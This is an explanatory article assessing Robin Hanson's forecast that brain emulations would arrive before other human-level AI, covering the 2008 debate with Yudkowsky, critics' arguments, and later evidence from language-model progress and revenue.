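# Defenses of the forecast that brain emulation would come before other human-level AI

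## What the emulation-first forecast said and who made it

Some futurists expected the first human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans do, to be a whole brain emulation (WBE). A WBE would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan, that responds to inputs as that brain would. The best-known proponent of this emulation-first forecast is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked as an AI researcher.

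The forecast compares emulation with software that people build by any other method. Of that software, large language models (LLMs) have since advanced the most. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to carry out tasks such as answering questions or writing software.

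### How an emulation would work

Hanson compares brain emulation to emulating old software, with the brain in place of the program. He told the science journalist Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that someone who wants an old program on a new computer can study the program, guess how it works and write a fresh version. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it without understanding the program at all.

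In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, Hanson names three technologies that brain emulation would require. The first is cheap, fast, parallel computers. The second is a scan with enough spatial and chemical detail to show which cells of which type connect to which. The third is a good model of how each type of brain cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. None of the three was ready when he spoke, but he thought all of them plausibly would be within a century or so.

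The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the procedure in a 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would extract a map of the connections. Programmers would then combine the map with mathematical models of the different neuron types and run the result on a very large computer. The map shows only where signals can go, so the models have to supply how each cell responds to them.

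Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate something that scientists cannot explain. Hanson replied that engineers need to understand how each cell type processes signals, but not why the whole system works. His timetable depended on how much of a cell's inner machinery the models must include, because more detailed models would take longer to develop and each emulation would need more computing power.

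Hanson calls an emulated human an "em". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog debate of late 2008 in which the word caught on. Hanson proposed it to replace "bots", the word he had been using. His opponent Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted it, though he asked what was wrong with the older term "uploads". *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) defines an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain. An em would have that person's mental habits, but it would also be a computer file, so its owner could copy it exactly or run it at another speed. A "kilo-em", for example, thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. Hanson assumes that the owner could also start, stop or erase an em but could do little else to it, and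 could not, for instance, splice one person's musical skill into another's memories.

### Three claims that can fail separately

People discussing the forecast tend to conflate three claims. The order claim is about which route will reach human-level AI first. The timing claim is about when emulation, or human-level AI of any kind, will arrive. The conditional claim is about what the world would be like if emulations were cheap.

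Suppose that in 2035 a company builds software that can do nearly all human mental work without using brain scans, and that in 2060 a laboratory runs the first working em. The order claim would be false, but the timing claim would be true, because 2060 falls within the two to six decades that Hanson gave emulation in 2008. The conditional claim would remain untested. Hanson worked it out for a world in which ems are the only machine intelligence, and the ems of 2060 would enter an economy that already had other artificial workers.

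He made this last distinction himself when commenters attacked his 2008 account of an em economy. He answered that the post assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that how likely this was to happen was a topic for other posts.

Most of the 2016 book is about the conditional claim. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, then uses textbook economics and other social and physical science to work out what follows. In this scenario, once firms have scanned about 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to an emulated mind, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. The world economy might double every few weeks. Biological humans live comfortably off their assets at the edges of em society, and the era may end within a year or two of ordinary time.

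In 2008, critics also disputed Hanson's view of what would happen if ems came first, which is a separate question from whether they would. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, granted that ems might come first but thought the consequences would be far worse than Hanson expected. He argued that the first successful project could copy a few loyal experts millions of times and run them fast, giving it a workforce with one set of aims and no leaks. Hanson doubted that a leading project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He expected profit-seeking firms to choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and he did not think copies of such people would hold together as a cartel. Yudkowsky argued that any technique good enough to make emulations a thousand times more efficient would also be good enough to make them smarter, so they would no longer be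 the familiar humans of Hanson's economics.

### What Hanson wrote in 2008 and 2016

Hanson made the forecast in a post of 18 November 2008 that summarized his differences with Yudkowsky before their main debate. He wrote that they both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that they both saw two feasible approaches: "direct hand-coding", which would rest on a few big insights and many small ones, and the emulation of real human brains. He said they "disagree modestly" about which was more likely to succeed first. He wrote "I guess emulation will come first", because trend projections put emulation two to six decades away and most veteran AI researchers thought hand-coding would take many decades to succeed.

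*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of how the debate's predictions had fared, cites the same page for the view that ems were "marginally more likely" to come first. Hanson's own word was "modestly", and it described the gap between his odds and Yudkowsky's. The paraphrase is a reasonable guess, because if the two men were on opposite sides of even odds and only modestly apart, neither can have been very sure. But Hanson gave no number in that post for how likely ems were to come first. He did give one for the question that divided them most, whether a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky would say over 10 percent.

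Hanson's dates are more definite than his odds. In 2008 he expected emulation in two to six decades, or between 2028 and 2068, so even at the end of 2026 that period has not begun.

In 2016 he was less specific about the date but made a stronger claim about the order. According to the summary on the book's website, ems will displace humans in most jobs once they are cheap, "within perhaps a century", and the next economic era, after foraging, farming and industry, is "likely" to come from AI in the form of brain emulations. Hanson adds that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, which leaves a substantial period of high demand for em labor. This goes further than claiming that emulation will come first. If emulation arrived only six months before other human-level AI, it would still have come first, but there would be almost no age of em because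 other AI would start competing with ems almost at once.

Hanson was more guarded when he talked about the book. He told Horgan that the scenario might not happen, and that if the future is important enough for a hundred books, each scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves one. In his talk he said emulation was not obviously going to happen but was plausible enough to consider. He compared it with the slow accumulation of ordinary software, which he thought would need two to four centuries at its past pace. Saying only that emulation has a one percent chance, and so deserves a book, does not imply that it will come before other human-level AI. The chapter summaries do make that claim, and later events can be evidence against it.

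The kind of AI that emulation was compared with also changed between the two dates. In 2008 it was "hand-coded" AI, a phrase that fits a language model badly, because people write the code that trains the model but its knowledge comes from the training. One could argue from this that the 2008 forecast never covered such systems. The 2016 wording does include them, since it compares ems with all AI that is not based on emulation.

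Yudkowsky did not come any closer to describing a language model. In another post from the debate, he listed ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the best available neural networks on a supercomputer and duplicating a brain part by part. He conceded that duplicating the brain would work given enough time and resources, but he did not concede this for the neural networks.

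### Who held only part of it

Yudkowsky accepted that emulation was possible but expected another kind of AI to come first. He committed himself to very little on timing; *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his summary, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". He also objected to classifying emulations as AI. He told Hanson that they "are not part of the AI family" and belong with modified humans, and that they would bring human resentments and breakdowns with them. By that definition, an emulation could never be the first human-level AI, even if one were built first. Hanson's forecast needs a broader definition that counts emulations as a form of AI, which the 2016 summary adopts explicitly.

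*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, published by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008, examined the feasibility of emulation by describing the levels of detail at which one might model a brain and what each would require. Sandberg later built a statistical model of when emulation might become possible. During the debate, Hanson drew on the roadmap to argue that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, leaving room for large savings afterward. A study of what emulation requires can make its arrival more credible, but forecasting that it will come first also requires an estimate of how fast the rest of AI will progress.

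In a 2014 article, Bostrom wrote that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence and that "we don't know which of them will get there first". He saw the attraction of emulation, which would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". But he also gave a reason to doubt that it would come first. He thought the same tools would probably allow a cruder emulation, a "distorted human-ish mind", well before anyone could copy a person faithfully. Even earlier, the research would probably lead to what he called neuromorphic AI, which borrows elements from the brain without being biologically realistic throughout. If he was right, funding emulation research could cause another kind of AI to arrive before emulation. He professed no strong opinion on dates, but he thought a survey of AI researchers that gave even odds of human-level machine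 intelligence by 2050 "doesn't seem entirely crazy". He defined human-level machine intelligence there as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

Hanson's website opens with the remark that many people think the first truly smart robots will be ems, or brain emulations. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed several groups of researchers on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Forty-six percent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, a small field that aims directly at human-level AI, chose whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI did. Respondents were not asked which approach would succeed first, so the survey is only a rough measure of support for the forecast, but the gap is wide enough to show that the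 idea had a following in that small field and almost none among the most cited AI researchers.

### The position by 2023

By 2023 the public was using language models on a large scale, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. Nobody had emulated the brain of any mammal, even a mouse. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* said that AI was "well on its way", while brain emulations, or ems, seemed "as distant as they did in 2008". It judged Yudkowsky's view of which would come first far more accurate than Hanson's, but counted this as only a small update in his favor because both men had stressed how wide their timelines were.

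GPT-4 was not human-level AI, so strictly speaking emulation could still come first, and the earliest date in the 2008 timing claim was still five years away. The 2016 claim that other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived was the hardest to defend. It could be true only if language models had covered much less of that distance than they seemed to have, or if they soon stopped advancing while emulation caught up.

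## The argument that emulation would come before AI built another way

In his TED talk *What Would Happen If We Upload Our Brains to Computers?*, Hanson described three routes to robots as smart as people. Programmers could keep slowly accumulating better software, researchers could discover a powerful new theory of intelligence, which he doubted, or engineers could port the software of the human brain. If the first two routes are slow or unlikely, emulation can take many decades and still come first.

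That argument weakens whenever ordinary AI speeds up. About three years after *The Age of Em* appeared, Hanson published a theory of why the software people write should stay behind brains at the things brains do best. He then used it in another blog post to argue that the world of his book would come about. With the emulator comparison added, his case has four premises:

1. People can run old software on a new machine through an emulator without understanding the software, and they could treat a brain the same way.
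2. The brain's software is highly integrated and abstract. Human programmers rely on separate modules, which makes their software quicker to build but also quicker to decay.
3. For a long time, therefore, matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investment.
4. No single invention will deliver general AI and so make that investment unnecessary.

If all four hold, written software stays short of human level for a long time, and emulation, which reuses the brain's software instead of replacing it, can arrive first. Hanson's post reached a slightly different conclusion, that ems could take back many tasks humans had lost to software. New technology, he argued, sometimes replaces the old entirely and sometimes does not. Asphalt roads carry far more traffic than gravel ones, but people who have cars still walk. Old technology lasts longer when the work is more varied,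 and mental work is extremely varied. Computers threaten human workers anyway, because computer hardware keeps improving while biological brains do not, a handicap that emulation would remove. On this basis he raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5 percent to 80 percent, and he offered to bet on it at even odds.

Even if this reasoning is right, computers could do a large share of the world's mental work before anyone runs an em. The reasoning supports the view that ems would find jobs whenever they came, but that is not enough to show that they would come before other human-level AI.

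### Running a brain without understanding it

Anyone can run an executable file that factors large numbers, but working out its algorithm from the file is hard. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AI risk and doubts that emulation will come first, uses this example and grants that it has some force. Hanson also pointed out to Horgan that people have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. He counted eyes, ears and hands as such organs.

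The executable runs because engineers designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction does. Everything particular to the program is in the file. For a brain, the scan takes the place of the file, and the models of each cell type take the place of the processor's manual. This works if a brain consists of a huge number of copies of fairly few types of parts. Laboratories could then study each type once, and the scan would show how the parts are arranged. If the parts differ in ways that a scan does not show, engineers would have a wiring diagram of components whose behavior they do not know.

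In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) gives reasons to expect emulation to be difficult. Neurons come in many types and compute inside their cell bodies, axons and dendrites. They use about 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signaling chemicals, and some signals pass between them without a synapse. Most of these findings surprised neuroscientists, and Eth thinks it would be naive to expect no more surprises. He concludes that emulation would probably need probes small enough to observe living synapses at work, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap proposed relying on automated scanning and laboratory experiments on neurons.

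On the other hand, a rough copy of a brain may still work. Fever or alcohol alters the chemistry of the whole brain and the person usually still functions, so an emulation with errors of that size could be useful. Eth also accepts that brains are resilient to small disturbances. But leaving out a whole class of signals might not be a small disturbance.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, has moved away from the idea that engineers can emulate a brain without understanding it. He said in a podcast interview that he might once have emphasized how little they needed to know beyond the basic mechanisms. He now finds that view a bit naive, because it assumes that the team collected the right data, converted it correctly into the numbers the model uses, and chose the right model. These assumptions need testing, and to test a model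 of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the team must already know a good deal about how a human hippocampus works. Only then can it ask whether the model matches the hippocampus of one particular man, whom Koene calls Steve. On his account, the team must understand human brains in general but not everything about Steve's.

Someone who writes an ordinary emulator can avoid this problem by running the old program and comparing its output with the original. People who knew Steve could test a complete em in a similar way, by talking to it. But the team could run that test only once every part was in place, and if the em spoke gibberish, they could not tell from that which part was wrong.

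### What partial knowledge of the brain would produce first

Byrnes extends Koene's point. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he argues that people trying to build an emulation would necessarily come to understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AI without emulating anyone. Somebody would then presumably build it before emulation was ready. He returned to the theme in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Bostrom raised the same possibility in 2014 in his remarks on neuromorphic AI.

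Koene's point does not fully support Byrnes's conclusion. A team might know what activity a healthy hippocampus produces, and so be able to check a model of one, without knowing what algorithm that activity carries out. Byrnes accepts that reasonable people could disagree about this. He answers that the physical details are so complicated that a team would fail to measure some of the important ones unless it already knew what they were for.

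One safety argument against emulation research explains how partial success could lead to rival AI. Researchers will get brain data in stages, with small brains before large ones, some regions before others, and fast electrical signals before the slow changes behind learning. Anyone able to copy a whole human brain would earlier have been able to copy a patch of its cortex, and AI developers are well placed to find uses for one. Where researchers cannot measure something, they will be tempted to substitute machine learning and train the model until it performs well, which makes it more capable but less like the person. The shortcuts that would make emulation arrive sooner would therefore also help rival AI.

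This argument has little historical support so far, because AI seems to have taken little from neuroscience. Its defenders can answer that neuroscience has not yet learned enough about how brains work to offer much that AI could use. Supporters of emulation also expect some transfer. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives as a reason for the research that brain emulation models would help people study the computational solutions found in nature and use them elsewhere.

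Eth compares the routes by what each would require.

| Route | How people would build it | Main technologies | Knowledge of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from scratch | Programmers devise algorithms that yield intelligence | Computer hardware, AI research | None required |
| Brain-inspired AI | Researchers study the brain and borrow some of its architecture | Computer hardware, neuroscience | More conceptual: general principles of how brains process information |
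| Whole brain emulation | Technicians scan one person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it | More computer hardware, neuroscience, nanoscale probes | More detailed: what the parts of each cell do |

Emulation needs everything that brain-inspired AI needs except some of the conceptual understanding, but it also needs more hardware and a new kind of probe, so it would normally arrive later. Eth argues that two technologies with so much in common would probably arrive close together, so faster work on probes might be enough to reverse their order. He wanted emulation to come first because he thought an emulated human would have human compassion as well as human intelligence, which would make it safer than the alternatives.

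AI built from scratch does not depend on any of this. Eth thought that advanced enough hardware and AI research would make it possible, and that each would speed up the other, since better computers let researchers test algorithms faster and better algorithms help design chips. He also thought that very large computing resources might let people "brute-force" general AI without understanding it well.

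He also noted that the long lead assumed in Hanson's book has to last until ems cost less than human labor and the economy has roughly settled into its new state, even though the ems themselves could be working on a rival AI. Even a small spillover from emulation research to other AI makes that assumption harder to defend.

### Why brains might keep their lead over written software

Hanson set out his theory of software in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, which describes two ways to keep a large body of code manageable. Abstraction replaces many similar pieces with a few general ones, and modularity limits the connections between pieces so that a change to one forces few changes to others.

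A programmer with a new task usually writes a new module. Memory is plentiful, so the programmer puts only limited effort into organizing the code well. Evolution could not work this way, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, and evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware. Each new ability required growing more brain, deleting something old or finding a more compact way to represent what was already there. Hanson thinks that over eons this produced code that is hard to take apart but very well organized, and that this explains why brains are so general and survive local damage so well.

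The theory also explains what he calls rot. As people adapt a program to new conditions, it becomes more fragile and harder to change usefully, until they abandon it and write another. He expected artificial code to take over narrow tasks that change quickly, and brains to keep doing broad, tangled ones, such as those near the top of organizations.

Rafal Smigrodzki raised an early objection on a futurist mailing list in 2016. He argued that brains are modular and organize themselves from a small number of principles, so someone who knew those principles could build a generic human mind without copying anyone's. Hanson (2016) replied in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that extracting a generic mind from scanned brains would be like receiving dozens of old financial programs without their source code and trying to abstract a general financial system from them. He added that nobody knew the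 brain to be more modular than typical software, or to rest on so few principles.

How modular brains are is still disputed. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) treats modularity as critical to humans' efficient learning and strong generalization, whereas Hanson thinks brains are general because they gave up modularity for integration. A brain could be modular in some respects and integrated in others, so the two views may be partly about different things. But Hanson's theory needs a clear difference in kind between brains and software, and that difference would blur if modularity, a leading feature of software, turned out to be a leading feature of brains too.

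The forecast depends more on how much of the brain's skill is innate than on how modular the brain is. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that evolution built specialized modules into the brain with the view that the brain develops its modules through a general learning mechanism. If most of the brain's skill is innate, AI built another way would have to match an enormous amount of evolved design. If the brain learns most of its skill within one lifetime through a general mechanism, such an AI would need a good enough learning mechanism and enough to learn from.

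Hanson proposed testing his theory by checking whether software written by other software is even more modular, worse organized and quicker to rot than software written by people. He expected it to be, because software is less integrated than a brain. He thought the data probably existed but had not found it. A programmer who commented on the post gave the example of code that tools generate from a database's layout. It goes out of date whenever the layout changes, and programmers regenerate it instead of editing it. That fits the theory, but those tools follow fixed rules. Code written by language models, which learned from human programmers, would be a better test.

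Even if the theory is right, it does little to show whether emulation or other human-level AI would come first. Hanson wrote that artificial code might eventually become as well integrated as brain code, but that "if ems are possible before then" the descendants of brain code may have improved too. This leaves open whether ems will be possible before then, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether one invention could settle the race

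Hanson has argued for years against the idea that one research team will find a few key insights and quickly build a system that outdoes everyone at almost every mental task. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists posts by Hanson on the subject from 2011, 2013, 2019 and 2022. Hanson's main evidence is that innovation in computer science has come in steps no larger than in most other fields. He called the one-team scenario "pretty crazy", meaning that only a small minority of people should spend time on it.

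Such an insight could come from studying the brain. If the brain's abilities rest on a general learning mechanism, a team that worked it out might get much of the benefit at once, long before anyone could emulate a person. Hanson can call this improbable, but his reason comes from the record of computer science, and computer scientists have not yet had a working account of the brain to copy.

Other AI could also reach human level before emulation through small, ordinary advances, without any great invention, so Hanson's forecast also requires those advances to be slow. When Gizmodo asked him why ems, rather than advanced algorithms, would do the work in his scenario, he said that people still pay far more to rent human workers than to rent machines, and he cited veteran AI researchers who reported seeing little progress.

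### What language models do to the argument

A single language model can now translate, summarize, write software and answer questions across most academic subjects. These skills come from training on human text, without anyone scanning a brain or writing a separate module for each one.

Emulation appealed to people because it would give them a working mind without first having to explain intelligence, as other approaches seemed to require. This advantage is not unique to emulation, because training a neural network also produces a working system without such an explanation. Developers can run a language model without knowing how it arrives at most of its answers, just as Hanson's engineer can run an old program without reading it. Of the two methods, Yudkowsky had conceded only that copying a brain would eventually work. Neural networks have since got further, and they need neither a scan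 nor a model of every type of brain cell.

Language models fit badly into Hanson's contrast between evolved code and written code. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* mentions software of their kind in one sentence, where he notes that statistical analysis of large datasets generates a few parts of artificial code. A neural network has to use the same fixed set of numbers for every task. That is arguably closer to the tight limits under which Hanson thinks evolution worked than to the conditions of a human programmer, who can start a new file for each new skill. Hanson's reason for expecting artificial code to be badly organized applies much less to language models, though this does not show that they are as well organized as brains.

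Hanson was right that competing with brains would be expensive. Salatiello attributes the performance of modern AI to unprecedented amounts of data, computation and energy, far more than human intelligence requires. But how much is "unrealistically large" depends on what people are willing to spend, and companies have spent enough to get this far. Defenders of the forecast can still argue that reaching human level would cost more than anyone will pay. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* makes a stronger claim, that human thought is far more powerful and general than anything people know how to achieve with artificial code, however much hardware and labor they use. That claim is harder to defend, because language models owe much of their breadth to more hardware.

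His doubts about a single invention have held up best. Several companies build language models by similar methods, and none has achieved general AI while the others made no progress. His view of AI as a slow collection of many specific tools has held up less well, because developers have found that the same kind of training improves many skills together.

Hanson's theory offers a reply. Language models are software, so they may rot as other software does. In a podcast episode, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he said that "systems rot—and in the end we usually just throw them away", and he warned that a shrinking world population could leave much of today's software without funding. On another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, he discussed why AI is hard to maintain in the long run. If he is right, developers would have to keep paying to maintain today's AI abilities, and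 a poorer or less innovative society might stop.

The computer scientist Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, argues that software decays when people stop updating it and the systems around it change. Hanson thinks the updates themselves cause the decay, because each one leaves the program less flexible. A language model that nobody updates does fall behind the world, as Lemire's explanation implies. If updates make a model inflexible in the way Hanson describes, developers can train a new one. Hanson himself observes that when programmers change a program's source code, they run the compiler again instead of editing the old compiled version. A language model's training data and training program play much the same part as source code. Retraining is expensive, but it does not require anyone to untangle the old model.

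Maintenance costs also have little to do with which technology arrives first. If a company built human-level software before emulation existed and had to replace it every year, the software would still have come first. Software decay would support the claim that emulation would come first only if the expense stopped AI from reaching human level at all and emulation then overtook it.

Ems would decay too. Hanson thinks that what people learn over a lifetime slowly rots, making them less flexible with age, and he told Smigrodzki that it is very hard to make old software young again. An em's owner could go back to an earlier copy, but would lose whatever the em had learned since. Emulation also needs cheap computers and decades of further research, so a society too poor to maintain its AI would struggle to produce an em. Hanson seems to accept this. In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably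 the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he still saw "a substantial chance" that an em would be the first human-level AI, but he feared that the civilizational decline he expects would delay the age of em longer than he had hoped.

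## The reply that language models are still far from human-level AI

Hanson's main answer to the rise of language models is that they are nowhere near human level, so their present lead over emulation is little evidence of which will reach it first. He made this argument in Return, a technology magazine hosted by The Blaze, which asked six people when they would give even odds that a machine could match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson answered roughly 2150. He was very uncertain about the date but "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years", and offered to bet on it.

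Hanson's published answer is undated but seems to date from 2022. He mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E, early text and image generators from OpenAI, as the AI in the news, but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, from the same series, roon expected AI to match people in the physical world in 2037 and described that as perhaps 15 years away. If Hanson wrote in 2022, his thirty years run to about 2052.

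He drew partly on his own mistake. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics graduate student, he read about striking new demonstrations of AI and concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people. He left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He later decided that similar demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that people misjudge how far AI still has to go because their own minds feel simpler to them than they are.

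Hanson's other argument was about spending on AI. The world economy pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. Hanson wrote that AI's share of this spending had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and that the time to worry about AI displacing people would come when the share was high.

Hanson's forecasts have varied, but all have been long. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several centuries. The outline of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Is AGI Far* (February 2024) lists a segment on achieving full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, which would mean 2084 to 2114, just after a segment on an innovation pause lasting several centuries. The two are consistent if Hanson meant 60 to 90 years of progress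 at the usual pace, with the pause delaying part of it. In that case, human-level AI could arrive centuries after those dates. In the 2026 Info-Tech interview, he explained why innovation might slow, saying that falling population could begin to drag on growth in about 20 years.

### Why distance would protect the order claim

The forecast is about which technology reaches human level first. If language-model AI takes until 2150, a brain emulation first run in 2100 would come fifty years earlier, no matter how far ahead language models were in 2026. That lead matters only if it is a large part of the total progress needed. Someone who thinks both technologies still need most of that progress can consistently put the odds near even, although chatbots already work and no emulation exists. Hanson did this when he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language-model AI to reach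 human level first.

By answering 2150, Hanson kept his claim that emulation would come first but largely gave up the dates that had first made it look like the faster route. In 2008 he had expected emulation between 2028 and 2068, and in 2016 within perhaps a century. The 2150 date was his median for human-level AI of any kind, which he said might be built on language models or might be an emulation. The chance that emulation has succeeded by then therefore cannot be more than even, and is probably a good deal less. If the two routes were equally likely to succeed and independent, each would have about a 29 percent chance by 2150, since two such chances combine to make one half.

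The reply also gives no reason to think that brain emulation is advancing. It shows at most that either route could still reach human-level AI first, and someone who accepts all of it could still expect the route that is advancing to do so.

### How much the earlier false alarms prove

Hanson has counted the false alarms differently over the years. In *Return* he wrote of demonstrations every decade since 1950. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that interest had boomed in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and that another boom was under way. A 2023 post of his, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, described bursts of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. In 2026 he told Info-Tech that such bursts had come about every 30 years for over a century, and that he did not think the current one was the last.

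A record like that does justify doubt, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. If something has failed to happen on each of *n* occasions, the rule puts its chance on the next occasion at 1 in *n* + 2. After three earlier bursts, in the 1930s, 1960s and 1990s, the current one has a 1 in 5 chance of leading to human-level AI. If further bursts follow every thirty years, the chance that one of them has led to human-level AI reaches one third with the burst of the 2050s and one half with the burst of the 2110s. Counting by decades from 1950 gives similar results, with a chance of 11 percent for the 2020s, 27 percent by the end of the 2040s and 50 percent by the end of the 2090s.

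The record of false alarms, taken alone, gives a median not very far from Hanson's. But it puts roughly a quarter to a third of the probability in the next thirty years, so it doesn't support his confidence about that period. The calculation also uses no information about what present systems can do.

Hanson gave AI Impacts another argument for ruling out an early arrival. If human-level AI required a single leap that takes two centuries on average, the chance of its arriving would be about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it required a great many small steps, the wait would be nearly fixed, perhaps within 10 percent of the expected time, and the chance of its arriving next year would be close to zero. He thinks innovation mostly comes in small steps, because citations are spread across many research papers, in much the same pattern in every field, and locomotives improved fairly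 smoothly from about 1800 on. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump of progress, but one no bigger than other lumps in the previous 70 years of computing.

Small steps rule out an early arrival only if many of them remain, so Hanson needs to estimate how far along AI is. He told his interviewers that the best judges were people who had worked in AI for a long time, because they know how many simplifying assumptions lie behind a success like AlphaGo's. In the 1960s people thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything. Veterans of the field had learned that this was wrong, and he said he would be very surprised to meet one with broad experience who thought AI was almost at human level.

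Hanson did not accept every date that researchers gave, however. When surveys ask AI researchers directly, many answer 40 or 50 years. Hanson thinks those answers are unreliable because they change with the wording. In a large survey described on the blog Slate Star Codex, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2062. Asked when machines could do the same for any occupation, they gave 2139. The questions mean nearly the same thing, so the answers cannot both be right, but the inconsistency is no reason to prefer the later date.

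Hanson prefers to ask researchers how long the progress to date in their own subfield took and what fraction of the way to human level it covered. If a researcher answers that twenty years of work covered a tenth of the distance, the method gives 180 more years. AI Impacts used this method as one of its ways of asking researchers about timelines, and noted that Hanson had found it suggested much longer waits than asking directly. The method assumes that the pace will not change and that each subfield advances separately. Language models cast doubt on the second assumption, because one kind of training improved performance in many subfields at once.

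*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to using the earlier alarms at all, arguing that the modest effects of AI below human level are no guide to what happens near a threshold, much as a pile of uranium does little until it is large enough to sustain a chain reaction. A comment, evidently by Hanson, replies that the post offers no other basis for estimating rates. The post's objection is fair against using the past to predict what human-level AI would do, but weaker against using it to predict when such AI will arrive, which is all the claim about order needs.

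### What measured progress adds

In 2019 Hanson asked for evidence that the current boom differed from earlier ones in degree. Every boom had impressive examples, so they cannot provide that evidence, but a measurement that puts successive systems on one scale can. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates how long its test tasks take skilled people and then finds the task length at which each model succeeds 50% of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, and a model may finish much faster.

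In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A March 2026 correction by METR lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which barely affects this comparison. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The time horizon therefore grew at least 270-fold in about three years.

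METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, because too few of them are long. The series therefore cannot show whether growth has continued since the spring of 2026.

Progress has also sped up. METR's January table gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. Anyone who had projected the earlier pace forward, as Hanson's survey method does, would have expected much less progress than occurred. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take about seven more doublings, which is under two years at the faster rate and under four at the slower one. This is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will hold for tasks longer than METR can yet measure. But progress would have to slow sharply for Hanson's date to be right.

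Hanson can reply that METR measures the work that suits current AI best, since its tasks come mostly from software and must have a clear test of success. In the Info-Tech interview, he said he expected today's systems to do well where the worker has to construct something that fits specific, well-defined rules. He named software, where he had heard the most dramatic stories of higher productivity, and mathematics. He thought most people's jobs were not like that. A model that completes two-day programming tasks half the time may still be unable to run a clinic or negotiate a lease. METR's measurements make it hard to describe language models as one more round of demonstrations, but they provide little evidence about how much of the remaining work is of a different kind.

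### The payment test with numbers

This is why Hanson prefers to look at money. An employer who pays for AI has some reason to think it does useful work outside a test. The outline of the 2024 Cognitive Revolution episode includes a segment on why chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of AI's performance in the economy. In 2019 Hanson said he would like someone to track the automation of US jobs over time as a possible measure of AI progress.

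OpenAI and Anthropic receive the largest sums that customers pay directly for language models. Their revenue is usually reported as an unaudited run rate, which scales up a recent month or so to a full year. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, put OpenAI's at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported more than $40 billion. Six weeks later Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion. The increase is large enough that the later figure may be unreliable. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July.

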